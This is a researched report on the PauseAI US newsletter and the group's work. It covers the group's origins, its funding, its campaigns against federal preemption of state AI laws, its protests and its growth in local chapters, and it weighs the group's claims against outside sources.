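# The PauseAI US Substack newsletter as a record of the group's protests and lobbying

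## What is the PauseAI US newsletter, and who writes it?

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, until developers know how to keep such systems safe. Holly Elmore founded the group and directs it from Berkeley, California. It stages protests, trains volunteers to lobby their elected representatives and supports local chapters. The group tells supporters about this work under its own name in a free newsletter on Substack, a platform for publishing by email. The newsletter had only eleven posts by about March 2026.

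### How the group began

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems. Two months later Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. The group's name came from the letter, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

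The letter moved Elmore too. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, she writes that after it she saw an approach she could take on "that wasn't being tried". She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and was then researching wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Before that she had spent six years at Harvard organising for effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to look for ways to do the most good. Many people in that movement worry about AI, and some of them work at AI companies, which later caused tension. By the time The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* came out, she was running PauseAI in the US and had organised two protests, one against Meta's open release of its language models and one ahead of Britain's AI summit of November 2023.

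PauseAI US registered as a California public benefit corporation on 24 January 2024, according to the legal details on PauseAI's website. PauseAI tells its donors that it became a registered foundation in February 2024, so the US group is slightly older as a legal entity.

For its first year or so, PauseAI US had no tax-exempt status and operated under that of Manifund, a charitable funding platform, in return for 5% of its income. In a November fundraising post, PauseAI US (2024) described its application for 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities, as still pending. Longterm Wiki's *Pauseai Us*, a summary of the group's tax record, gives October 2024 as the date of exemption, so perhaps Elmore had not yet heard of the approval. A 501(c)(3) charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying, and Elmore put the limit at roughly 20% of spending. She had therefore also applied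 to set up a sister body, the PauseAI US Action Fund, under a different tax category that would let it raise money for lobbying without that limit.

### A separate organisation with a shared name

An outsider could easily mistake PauseAI US for a branch of PauseAI, whose website lists Elmore under "National Chapters", next to the organisers for Spain and Kenya. The same website describes national organisations as running their own campaigns. The two groups also had people in common. A draft version of PauseAI's teams page listed Elmore as leader of its protest team and Felix De Simone, who became her organising director, as leader of its lobbying team.

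PauseAI and PauseAI US are legally separate, however, and have different management. Meindertsma chairs PauseAI's board, and its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had run the French chapter, as PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* reports. Da Rui and Fournes's 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, opens with a note that it concerns PauseAI alone and that PauseAI US has "a different leadership team and approach".

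The distinction mattered in practice by then. In April 2026 reporters linked the suspect in an attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home to comments on PauseAI's server on the chat platform Discord. Elmore told Goldman that the server was public and global, and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. The two groups split openly later that year, when PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued at length about the decision under the post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

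The two groups are also funded differently. The Future of Life Institute is the largest single funder of PauseAI, the international group, according to Goldman. Elmore built PauseAI US on individual donations and a grant made to her personally, and her *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* describes her as its only fundraiser. PauseAI US has more money, though its constant appeals for donations make this easy to miss. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total funding at under $600,000 over three years, spread across more than fifteen countries. PauseAI US spent $249,000 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Around the end of 2025, Elmore's *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* gave a yearly budget of $440,000, in line with the year before. If that budget is right, PauseAI US spent more in two years than PauseAI received in three.

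### What it asks for, and why it asks for so much

PauseAI US's central demand is an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. On the volunteering site Idealist, the group says this means governments regulating the chips that the most powerful AI requires, stopping training runs above a set amount of computing power, and cooperating so that nobody builds unsafe systems in another country. A model acquires its abilities during training, and the computing power used is a rough measure of how capable it will be. Systems below the threshold would stay in use. In a call for volunteers, the group also names a second, more modest goal of federal and state safeguards on frontier AI.

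Elmore thinks the group can do good even if it doesn't win its treaty. PauseAI US wrote in 2024 that most of the benefit would probably come from "moving the Overton window", the range of policies that the public and politicians regard as open to discussion. Protests are the first step in this account. People who hear that AI might kill everyone see nobody protesting and conclude that the danger can't be that serious. A protest removes that reason for doubt and gives journalists something to film. The coverage shifts public opinion, and elected officials follow the public.

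The group's lobbying rests on the same idea. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what PauseAI US could add to the work of better-established policy groups in Washington. Elmore answered that her group's authority comes from grassroots support rather than prestige or expense, and that its blunter message makes the other groups' requests "seem more reasonable and safe". Scholars of social movements call this second benefit the radical flank effect. Elmore does not discuss the evidence for it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion reported a rough consensus among movement scholars that the effect is real, but admitted to having a low opinion of the field's standards.

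Another argument for a pause is that it is a simple demand that anyone can make, whereas much of AI safety concerns alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, which people outside the field can do nothing about. People who agree on little else can also support a pause. Elmore's list of supporters in 2024 included artists worried about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, climate activists and people whose main fear, like Elmore's, is human extinction. She argued that they didn't need to settle which danger was worst, since holding off on more powerful models would help with all of them.

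The theory has hardly changed since. On the donation site Every.org, PauseAI US repeats the 2024 text almost word for word and adds the slogan "We lead with a big ask", explaining that strong regulation would still be better than nothing. In 2024 the group had two lines of work, protesting and lobbying. The later text lists three, which are media (now including protests), volunteer-led local groups and grassroots lobbying.

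A plan that counts falling short as progress is hard to test. If Congress passes a modest safety law, the group can say it moved the Overton window, which may have moved even if Congress passes nothing. Elmore sees this as a strength, and complained in late 2025 that effective altruists treat her work as a desperate last attempt when it is "a strategy that works at all doses". A year earlier, a forum commenter had offered her a bet on whether an outside judge would find, after five years, that PauseAI had cut existential risk by 0.005 percentage points. She called the exercise "a guaranteed time suck", since few precise predictions would settle whether her group deserved the money. She may well be right, but that leaves the case for PauseAI US heavily dependent on the group's own interpretation of events.

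Da Rui and Fournes start from the same demand, but think it lacks a constituency, meaning enough organised voters that politicians who already agree can safely act. They assign stretching the Overton window to "radical activists" and describe their own protests as a way of showing how many people care. PauseAI US puts stretching the window at the centre of its work. PauseAI also wants to bring the idea of a pause into the mainstream, so the difference is one of emphasis.

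### The people behind it

For a time, Elmore ran the organisation almost alone. In a forum note written before her first hire (*Holly Elmore's Shortform*), she calls herself "a one woman show" on media communications. She had just corrected a mistake in the published description of a protest, which she said she felt terrible about, and she resolved that her first employee would check everything the group sent out.

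By November 2024 PauseAI US had three staff. Elmore was executive director. De Simone, the organising director, had moved to Washington that August to lobby Congress and run letter-writing workshops for volunteers. He had previously led an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago and worked on state environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California. Lee Green had just joined as director of operations after more than twenty years in consulting, much of it for nonprofits. Green was to organise the group's administration and legal compliance so that Elmore could spend her time on strategy and fundraising. About a year later Elmore said the group still had three staff, and she hoped to raise $1 million for 2026, partly to hire more.

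### The newsletter itself

Nobody signs the newsletter personally. The entry for *PauseAI US* in the newsletter directory Reletter lists the author only as "PauseAI US". PauseAI US is an organisation of three, so Elmore, De Simone or Green must be closely involved in the drafting, though volunteers may well help. The entry also shows the description "My Personal Substack", apparently Substack's default text.

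The series probably began between late 2024 and the middle of 2025. PauseAI US included a newsletter in its programme for the first half of 2025, alongside quarterly protests and monthly flyering, but didn't say whether it had already started. No. 5 came out in August 2025. Reletter labels the newsletter monthly, but only four numbered issues appeared in the seven months from August 2025 to February 2026, with a three-month gap after the first. Reletter counted eleven posts when the numbering had reached only eight, so at least three posts must be outside the numbered series.

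Reletter shows the title and opening line of the latest four issues, and the subjects in this table rest on those lines alone.

| Issue | Date | Opening line | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 5 | August 2025 | "AI Preemption Defeated! A tale of grassroots victory." | The Senate's removal of a ban on state AI laws |
| No. 6 | November 2025 | "Updates from PauseAI US:" | The group's own news |
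| No. 7 | December 2025 | "AI preemption and what comes next:" | The second attempt to override state AI laws |
| No. 8 | February 2026 | "Apply to PauseCon by February 20!" | Recruitment for a lobbying conference |

Preemption, the subject of two of the four, is when a federal measure overrides state laws or stops states from making them. No. 5 followed the Senate's 99–1 vote to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the federal budget bill (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025). No. 7 came out in the month that Republican leaders gave up on putting a similar measure into the annual defence bill (Transformer, *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*). PauseCon was a four-day training conference in Washington that April, which PauseAI US also advertised on the Effective Altruism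 Forum as its biggest event of the year.

Reletter's snapshot dates from about March 2026, so its list ends before PauseCon and well before the break with PauseAI. For those events, the group's account comes from forum posts, fundraising pages and interviews.

### Two other newsletters, and how far to trust this one

Two other Substacks are easy to confuse with this one. Elmore has a personal Substack, where she publishes her sharper essays on the rest of the AI safety world. PauseAI also has its own, listed in Reletter's *PauseAI* as the "Official PauseAI.info newsletter", with 39 issues over about two years and a good deal of general AI news, such as a papal encyclical that called for oversight of AI. The PauseAI newsletter seems to draw more response than the PauseAI US one. A recent issue showed the figures 26 and 5, apparently likes and comments, while the four PauseAI US issues each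 had between one and eight likes and at most one comment.

The two organisations also report on some of the same events. In its newsletter post *A new phase for PauseAI*, PauseAI describes the Senate vote that PauseAI US celebrated in No. 5, and credits "PauseAI volunteers and others" with contacting their senators. The Markup, which has no stake in either group, points to a few Republican senators who objected to the moratorium over deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. These accounts can all be true, since constituents' calls may have helped persuade those senators, but a newsletter written to the people who made the calls is weak evidence of how much the calls mattered.

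A newsletter for supporters is meant to keep them active and recruit more of them, so its writers have good reason to lead with a victory or a deadline and little reason to describe a congressional meeting that achieved nothing. The fundraising posts are often franker about setbacks because they have to show a need for money. In 2024, Elmore told potential donors that she had been "caught off-guard" when a major funder's main grant round gave her nothing, and she then answered skeptical questions in public.

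Small differences in how the group describes public support for a pause also matter. On Idealist, it describes its members as "belonging to the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI". On Every.org, it tells donors that most Americans have not heard that frontier AI can be paused. Elmore wrote in a forum comment that 70 to 80% of the public like the idea "if it's explained to them", which fits the Every.org statement much better than the Idealist one.

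## What did the group's lobbying on AI law achieve?

PauseAI US began regular lobbying in Congress in August 2024, when De Simone moved to Washington. In a November fundraising post, he wrote that he had spoken to 16 congressional offices from both parties. He focused on members of the House science committee, the Senate commerce committee and the House's bipartisan task force on AI. He planned to reach more than 50 other offices in the next six months and to hold briefings for dozens of congressional staff at a time.

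De Simone's main message was that the United States should seek an international pause. Staff often assume that America has to build the most powerful AI before China does. He told them that a system smarter than people was a "doomsday device", dangerous whoever built it, and that the winner of a race would not control it. He cited nuclear non-proliferation agreements as a precedent and explained how governments could check on each other, for instance by tracking chips or detecting large training runs. He also learned to call a pause "pro-safe innovation".

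De Simone concluded that the work was "low-hanging fruit". Staff in many offices had never heard that people might lose control of AI, so his group could shape their first impression of the problem. He found staff more receptive than one might expect, and occasionally even open to a pause.

These impressions come from a lobbyist whose salary the post was raising money for. In PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, which credits him, he warns volunteers that they will probably meet a staffer, not the legislator. Staffers listen to constituents as part of their job, and they will probably answer any request by promising to get back to them. A friendly meeting is therefore weak evidence of how a member of Congress will vote.

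A forum commenter trusted PauseAI US to run protests but was less sure about its lobbying. The commenter asked what it could add to better-established policy groups and why anyone should expect De Simone to be good at lobbying. In the comments under PauseAI US's post, Elmore conceded that De Simone was young and "hasn't had many years of experience at anything", but thought he had the right kinds of experience. De Simone said that in his environmental campaigns he had met with about 60 state legislative offices in Massachusetts and California, and that both states had passed the bills he worked on despite opposition from the fossil fuel and pesticide industries. He also said that two of the established groups, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, worked mostly on domestic regulation, while PauseAI US would make the case for a treaty.

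On Every.org, PauseAI US now reports a total of 194 meetings with lawmakers. The total may include meetings volunteers held with their own representatives, at PauseCon and elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether De Simone reached his 50 offices.

### The Gov't Action Kits

In September 2024, PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024) proposed sending parcels to every member of Congress, every state governor, the president, the vice president and the cabinet, about 600 people in all, and to 200 news outlets. Each parcel would hold a hand-signed letter, a booklet of ideas for legislation, a PauseAI T-shirt and baseball cap, and two books by Louis Berman, the programmer leading the project. A volunteer in the politician's own constituency would post it. The organisers wanted $40,000 on top of $10,000 that Berman had pledged, which comes to a little over $60 a kit.

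The organisers told potential funders, "In all truth, PauseAI hasn't had all that much success with grassroots lobbying." Volunteers had met dozens of politicians in the US and abroad with "mixed" results, and no government had passed a law or taken executive action in line with the group's proposal. The organisers blamed this on the message, which they called "a tough, tough sell". They didn't expect the kits to produce legislation and hoped only to start conversations. They described the project as education rather than lobbying, presumably because the law limits lobbying by charities.

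The mass mailing of kits to Congress, due in February 2025, probably never happened. PauseAI US left the kits out of its programme for the first half of 2025, published only two months after it drew up the plan, and its later appeal on Every.org doesn't mention them. The group was short of money and would have had good reason to tell donors that it had written to the whole of Congress. The organisers did seek money through a Manifund crowdfunding page, *AI-Risk Education for Politicians*, where the parcel contained Darren McKee's book *Uncontrollable* instead of Berman's. Coffey reported in *Book on AI by Louis Berman* that one of Berman's own books, *Catastrophe*, did come out.

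### The ten-year moratorium

The group's most celebrated campaign was about domestic regulation, although De Simone had presented the treaty as its speciality. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House text would have stopped states and local governments from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and automated decision systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It exempted laws that weren't specifically about AI and laws meant to spread the technology. Congress offered no federal safety rules in place of the state laws.

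PauseAI US acted a week before the full House voted, when Elmore and De Simone posted *[urgent] Americans* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 May. They asked people to call both their senators every day until the provision was gone, and then to call the Senate Budget Committee and the party leaders. Their script included an objection to the ban itself, but the specific request was for the senator to take a procedural step, raising a point of order under the Byrd Rule.

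Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, but a budget bill can pass by simple majority through a process called reconciliation. To keep the majority from passing unrelated laws this way, the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that don't directly affect federal spending or revenue. If a senator raises a point of order against such a provision and the presiding officer upholds it, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to overturn the ruling, as Lawfare explains. In practice the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, reviews the draft beforehand, and leaders usually follow her advice. Republicans held 53 seats, so an adverse ruling would almost certainly have killed the moratorium.

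The argument was reasonable against the House version, and *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a later account of the fight, says few people expected the ban to survive the rule. But a commenter under the call to action pointed out that the ban's backers already knew about the problem and had a plan to get around it. The commenter warned that daily calls about parliamentary procedure might not change any minds, whereas objections to the ban itself might move conservatives who cared about states' rights. The commenter also noted that anyone could still send the House a statement for the record. Two days later, PauseAI US gave its Bluesky followers instructions for doing so.

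The commenter was right about the backers. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, as Inside Privacy describes. States that wanted a share of the new funds would have to hold off regulating AI. That tied the measure to federal spending, and in June the parliamentarian let it stay in the bill. Americans for Tax Reform, in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium*, welcomed the ruling as the end of the provision's "largest hurdle". The Byrd Rule did not defeat the moratorium, although *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) identified two faults on which the parliamentarian had apparently not yet ruled. A later version of the group's call script left the rule out and had separate messages for undecided senators and for Republicans who already opposed the ban.

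Those Republicans decided the matter. On 30 June Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had reportedly reached a compromise with Cruz, but by the end of the day she was leading an amendment to strike the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 at about half past four the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The fight was closer than the margin suggests. Only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban*, and Cruz voted to strike it once he had lost.

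### Whose victory was it?

Newsletter No. 5, in August, opened with "AI Preemption Defeated! A tale of grassroots victory." In a fundraiser for call-tracking software, which it was advertising by late July, PauseAI US says it had inspired over a thousand calls from constituents, 500 of them "toward successfully preventing AI regulation preemption". Spread evenly over 100 senators, those 500 calls would be five each in nearly seven weeks.

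The true number of calls must be higher, because the group counted only those that people reported on an online form, and its appeal also reached people with no connection to it. Coffey, for example, reprinted the whole alert in her newsletter, *AI Endgame*. But even if the real figure were five times as high, each senator would have heard from only about one caller every other day.

Other opponents of the ban worked on a much larger scale. Issue One, a political reform group, says that it mobilised more than 60,000 grassroots advocates and brought former members of Congress to meetings on Capitol Hill. Public Citizen, a consumer group, lists 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, more than 130 advocacy groups and some conservative governors among the opponents. Republican senators have good reason to listen to Republican officials in their states who would lose powers. Blackburn's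 state had recently passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and the ban threatened that law. The coalition needed broad support because Microsoft, Meta and the White House's technology advisers all wanted the ban, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported.

PauseAI US gives reasons to think that as few as 500 calls could have an effect. In *Nationwide action workshop contact Congress about AI safety*, an invitation to a letter-writing session, the group says that according to research "even a handful of letters" can affect a congressional office. De Simone's reasoning, in a lobbying guide, is that most people never call or write, so those who do have an outsized effect.

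This is plausible when an office has heard little about a subject, as in many of De Simone's first meetings. It is much less plausible for the last week of June 2025, when senators were hearing about the moratorium from governors, companies and tens of thousands of other people. The best argument for the group's influence is that its supporters started calling in the middle of May, when a few calls might have alerted staff to a provision buried in a very long bill, though nobody has shown that they did.

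Which senators received the calls also matters more than how many calls there were. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Sixty calls to Blackburn's office would have mattered far more than five to each senator who had already decided. The group's total isn't broken down by state, so there's no way to tell whether callers reached the undecided senators.

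"Grassroots victory" is a fair description of what the whole coalition achieved, although its members included attorneys general and governors, who are not really grassroots. PauseAI US was a small part of the coalition, and the Senate would very probably have struck the moratorium without the group's calls.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Cruz immediately threatened to revive the measure, according to Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation*. In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass.

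The LessWrong post *Urgent everyone help us kill AI preemption again before this* appears to come from PauseAI US, since its link for callers leads to the software the group had been raising money for. The writer invited readers to three "Calling Congress power hours" on consecutive days and gave them a script for calling key offices on the Armed Services Committees. The writer credited the 99–1 vote to "public outcry", a more modest claim than the headline of newsletter No. 5. Newsletter No. 6, published the same month as the post, opened with "Updates from PauseAI US", so the group doesn't seem to have led the newsletter with this appeal.

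This attempt failed too. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, acknowledged that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption, as Transformer reported. There was no public vote, so the reasons for the failure are even harder to trace than in July. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* described a backlash from state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. The group's published totals have no separate figure for this round of calls.

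Newsletter No. 7 came out that month and opened with "AI preemption and what comes next". The administration next went around Congress. President Trump signed an executive order that gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). The order also used federal funding as leverage against the states, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explained. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so it did less than the moratorium would have. But it needed no vote in Congress, so a campaign built on calls to senators could do little to stop it. State officials were the opponents who could fight it directly, and California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican governor both objected.

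### The attempts of 2026

The next serious proposal came on 4 June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill with a three-year ban on some state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. They would also be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

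The 2026 draft is a harder case for PauseAI US than the moratorium was. In 2025 Elmore and De Simone had written that stopping the states "might be okay, if we could trust Congress to meaningfully regulate it instead". The moratorium came with no federal regulation, so they had no benefit to weigh against it. The 2026 draft would make audits of frontier developers compulsory. By the group's own theory of change, that would be progress even without a pause, but for three years the draft would also block new state laws on how developers build their models. Whether the exchange would be worthwhile depends largely on how demanding the audits would be, and one safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

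Most of the visible resistance again came from larger organisations. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) had led more than 40 child-safety, labour, environmental and watchdog groups in urging Trahan to reject any such deal. It also published a survey in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, though the result deserves some caution because it comes from a campaign group. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times.

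Preemption was still contested in September. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that a super PAC partly funded by OpenAI's president was paying to promote it. By then, Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill in the Senate with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. At the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

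PauseAI US now says on Every.org that it has prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails to lawmakers. This total isn't comparable with the thousand calls it reported in 2025, because the new figure includes emails, which are much easier to send.

### State bills

The group also lobbied for some of the state laws that preemption would have blocked. In 2024 De Simone ran workshops where volunteers emailed and called California legislators during the hearings on SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. PauseAI US's *Donate to help Pause AI* mentions the workshops but not the veto.

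The same appeal describes a more ambitious plan to put a version of SB 1047 directly to California's voters in 2026. The group was working on it with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. The measure would have imposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer took reasonable care. The group called the idea "speculative" and was still looking for funders. Its later appeal on Every.org does not mention the initiative, which suggests that the plan stalled.

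In New York, PauseAI US lobbied for a bill that became law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required the largest AI developers to have a safety plan, in June 2025, and PauseAI US posted Governor Kathy Hochul's phone number so that supporters could ask her to sign it. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the text with the wording of SB 53, a California law passed after the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 makes large AI companies publish transparency reports, as Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) explains. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* said that Hochul had gutted the bill. She signed the RAISE Act that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025).

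## How did the group run protests, build local chapters and raise money?

PauseAI US grew out of street protests, and in late 2024 it still called them the core of its volunteer organising.

### Protests

In February 2024 Elmore led a protest at OpenAI. She had planned it about six weeks ahead as a general protest against the company. After news came out that OpenAI had revised its usage policy and taken a contract with the Pentagon, she made reversing this the protest's "small ask". The next day Elmore called the protest successful. By her account, one protester had already sent her a document accusing her of deceptive practices. Her press release contained an error, and the protester thought she should have changed the theme more thoroughly or called the event off.

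Elmore later told a forum user that the San Francisco protests had drawn a steady 25 to 40 people, though by then the group was active in more places. The group limited what protesters could do. Two early participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to commit civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, and they founded a separate group, Stop AI.

PauseAI US held a much bigger protest in front of the Capitol on 13 April 2026, during PauseCon. It had promised its "largest demonstration ever", and De Simone's *A future worth fighting for* put the crowd at close to 100. Dozens of volunteers from 18 states were already in Washington for the conference and probably made up much of the crowd. The turnout is therefore better evidence of the group's ability to bring together committed volunteers than of its appeal to people in Washington.

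Two protests earlier that year drew more people. In March, nearly 200 people, including PauseAI members, marched in San Francisco under the banner "Stop the AI Race", according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). More than 300 joined a London march that PauseAI's British branch organised with other groups, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI.

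| Date | Place and target | Organiser | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI US | Reverse the change that preceded the Pentagon contract | Probably 25–40, as at its other San Francisco protests |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Meta offices, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives should publicly support a pause | Over 300 |
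| March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI offices, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Companies should halt frontier development if all the leading labs do | Nearly 200 |
| 13 April 2026 | US Capitol, Washington | PauseAI US and its Washington chapter | A treaty to pause AI development, and regulation of superintelligent AI | Close to 100 |

The group expects protests to work by giving journalists something to film. The Capitol protest got Elmore's picture to the top of Goldman's article in *Fortune*, but the article was about the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home three days earlier. Elmore was travelling to Washington when the attack happened and faced questions about the suspect when she landed. She told Goldman that she kept having to switch between work she was proud of and commenting on a "horrible event" that had nothing to do with her group.

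### Do small protests do more harm than good?

Some people who share Elmore's worries about AI think that a protest of 30 people could make the cause look unserious. One critic argued to her in a forum discussion that most people have never heard that AI might kill everyone, and are instinctively wary of an organised crowd opposing something strange. The critic added that passers-by learn very little about the cause from a protest, whereas a flyer can link to a careful argument, and that AI companies could encourage the press to associate the protesters with vandals or with the Unabomber, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. The critic didn't claim to know that the harm outweighed the benefit, but thought Elmore should have tried to find out, perhaps by polling bystanders.

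Elmore answered that small protests are the only way to get to big ones, and that the fear of backfiring had no basis. She admitted there was no good dataset on the question. Historians can study movements that won, but too many things happened at once to establish what made the difference. She was still confident in her own model of social change.

A PauseAI volunteer who handed out flyers in busy public places reported that almost everybody disliked AI, and that the most suspicious people were those who thought the volunteers were promoting it. Between a quarter and a half were open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, or had already heard it. Most of the others didn't argue, but paid more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. These observations are useful, but they come from an enthusiast and cover only people willing to stop and talk. They also concern conversations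 about flyers, which the critic did not object to.

Another participant disputed the claim that big protests grow out of small ones. This person had joined protests against SOPA, an American bill on internet piracy, and against a railway station project in Germany, and remembered both as large almost from the start. The participant argued that a protest movement that doesn't grow for many months probably never will. Others replied that the railway protesters could draw on decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. They added that after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, there were mass protests in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, while countries without one hardly reacted.

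The Fukushima example supports a more modest claim than Elmore's, that some shock will eventually make many people angry about AI and that organisers already in place can then use that anger. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* makes a similar case, but says the trigger is likely to be mass job losses or a surveillance scandal rather than the risk of extinction. That would favour a group like PauseAI US, which already welcomes people with other concerns.

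Elmore's attendance figures are the best evidence against her stronger claim, since they show that the San Francisco protests had stayed about the same size. The march of nearly 200 in the same city could support either side, because its organisers drew several times her usual crowd under a different name, but existing groups supplied some of the marchers.

The worry about being associated with violence came partly true in April 2026, when reporters connected the suspect in the Altman attack to the movement through posts on PauseAI's public chat server. No protest was involved. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both PauseAI and Stop AI, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. This objection is to the message and would apply equally to a book or a podcast. Mauro Lubrano, who studies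 anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating violent groups with people who want regulation or a pause. Neither offered evidence that a small crowd does more damage than a large one.

### Local groups

If protests matter mainly because they keep organisers ready, the number of working local groups is a better measure of progress than the size of any crowd. Elmore had committed to local groups early. In late 2024 a donor asked whether to give to PauseAI or to PauseAI US. She replied on the fundraising page *PauseAI US 2025 through Q2* that both groups wanted local, in-person communities, but that PauseAI's focus on online volunteering worked against that goal. She planned to hire staff to direct volunteers towards protests and grassroots lobbying, instead of leaving them to invent their own projects.

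The main recruitment drive came in April 2025, when De Simone (2025) asked in *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* for volunteers who knew something about AI governance and could spare five to ten hours a week. A leader would hold public events, organise meetings with federal and state officials in the district, get to know local activists and journalists, and join in national campaigns. De Simone welcomed students with a few months of campus organising as well as people with decades of experience. Students could also take a summer internship with similar duties and regular training workshops.

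The group later seems to have raised its requirements for local group leaders. The role now takes five to 15 hours a week, according to *Local Group Leader*, a listing on an effective altruism website. The work includes collecting petition signatures and running social media accounts, and candidates need strong experience of grassroots organising.

The number of local groups rose quickly. In an invitation to a letter-writing workshop in 2025, PauseAI US said it had groups in nine cities. By March 2026, its listing for local leaders mentioned 20 cities. At PauseCon the following month, one attendee understood that there were about 30 groups and that the organisers wanted roughly 75 by the end of the year. By May, PauseAI US was telling donors on Every.org that it had founded "over 50 local groups across 25 states".

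The number of local groups could have grown from 30 to more than 50 in about a month if many people went home from PauseCon and started one. More likely, the larger figure counts every group ever founded, including some that have stopped meeting. The same figure was still on the page in October, so either growth had slowed sharply or nobody had updated the text. PauseAI US hasn't said on the page how many of its local groups are active.

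Another sign that the group struggled to keep up appears in *Best way to start a local group*, in which a volunteer reports applying to start a chapter and hearing nothing for more than a month. The volunteer had only just realised that PauseAI and PauseAI US were separate organisations, and wondered whether to start a PauseAI chapter instead. In the meantime, they set up a coffee meetup, but complained that although they felt motivated, their energy was "mostly being wasted". An organisation with three staff can easily overlook an application, but its model depends on volunteers this keen.

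In April 2026, a year after the recruitment drive began, PauseAI US was also advertising on Idealist for leaders in Seattle, Philadelphia, Detroit, Miami and at least six other cities. Some of these cities may already have had a local group that needed a new leader.

The active groups showed some ingenuity. At PauseCon, one organiser described canvassing the queue outside a music festival, and others immediately planned to do the same. Another had run a petition stall with "AI" on its banner. Passers-by asked whether the stall was for or against AI, and many signed at once when they heard it was against. A third had followed up with a representative's office for weeks until it relented. Volunteers had travelled from as far as Boise and Anchorage.

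### PauseCon

PauseCon took place in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. PauseAI US advertised it as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying, where participants would learn how to talk to Congress and build local support, then meet with the offices of their own senators and representative.

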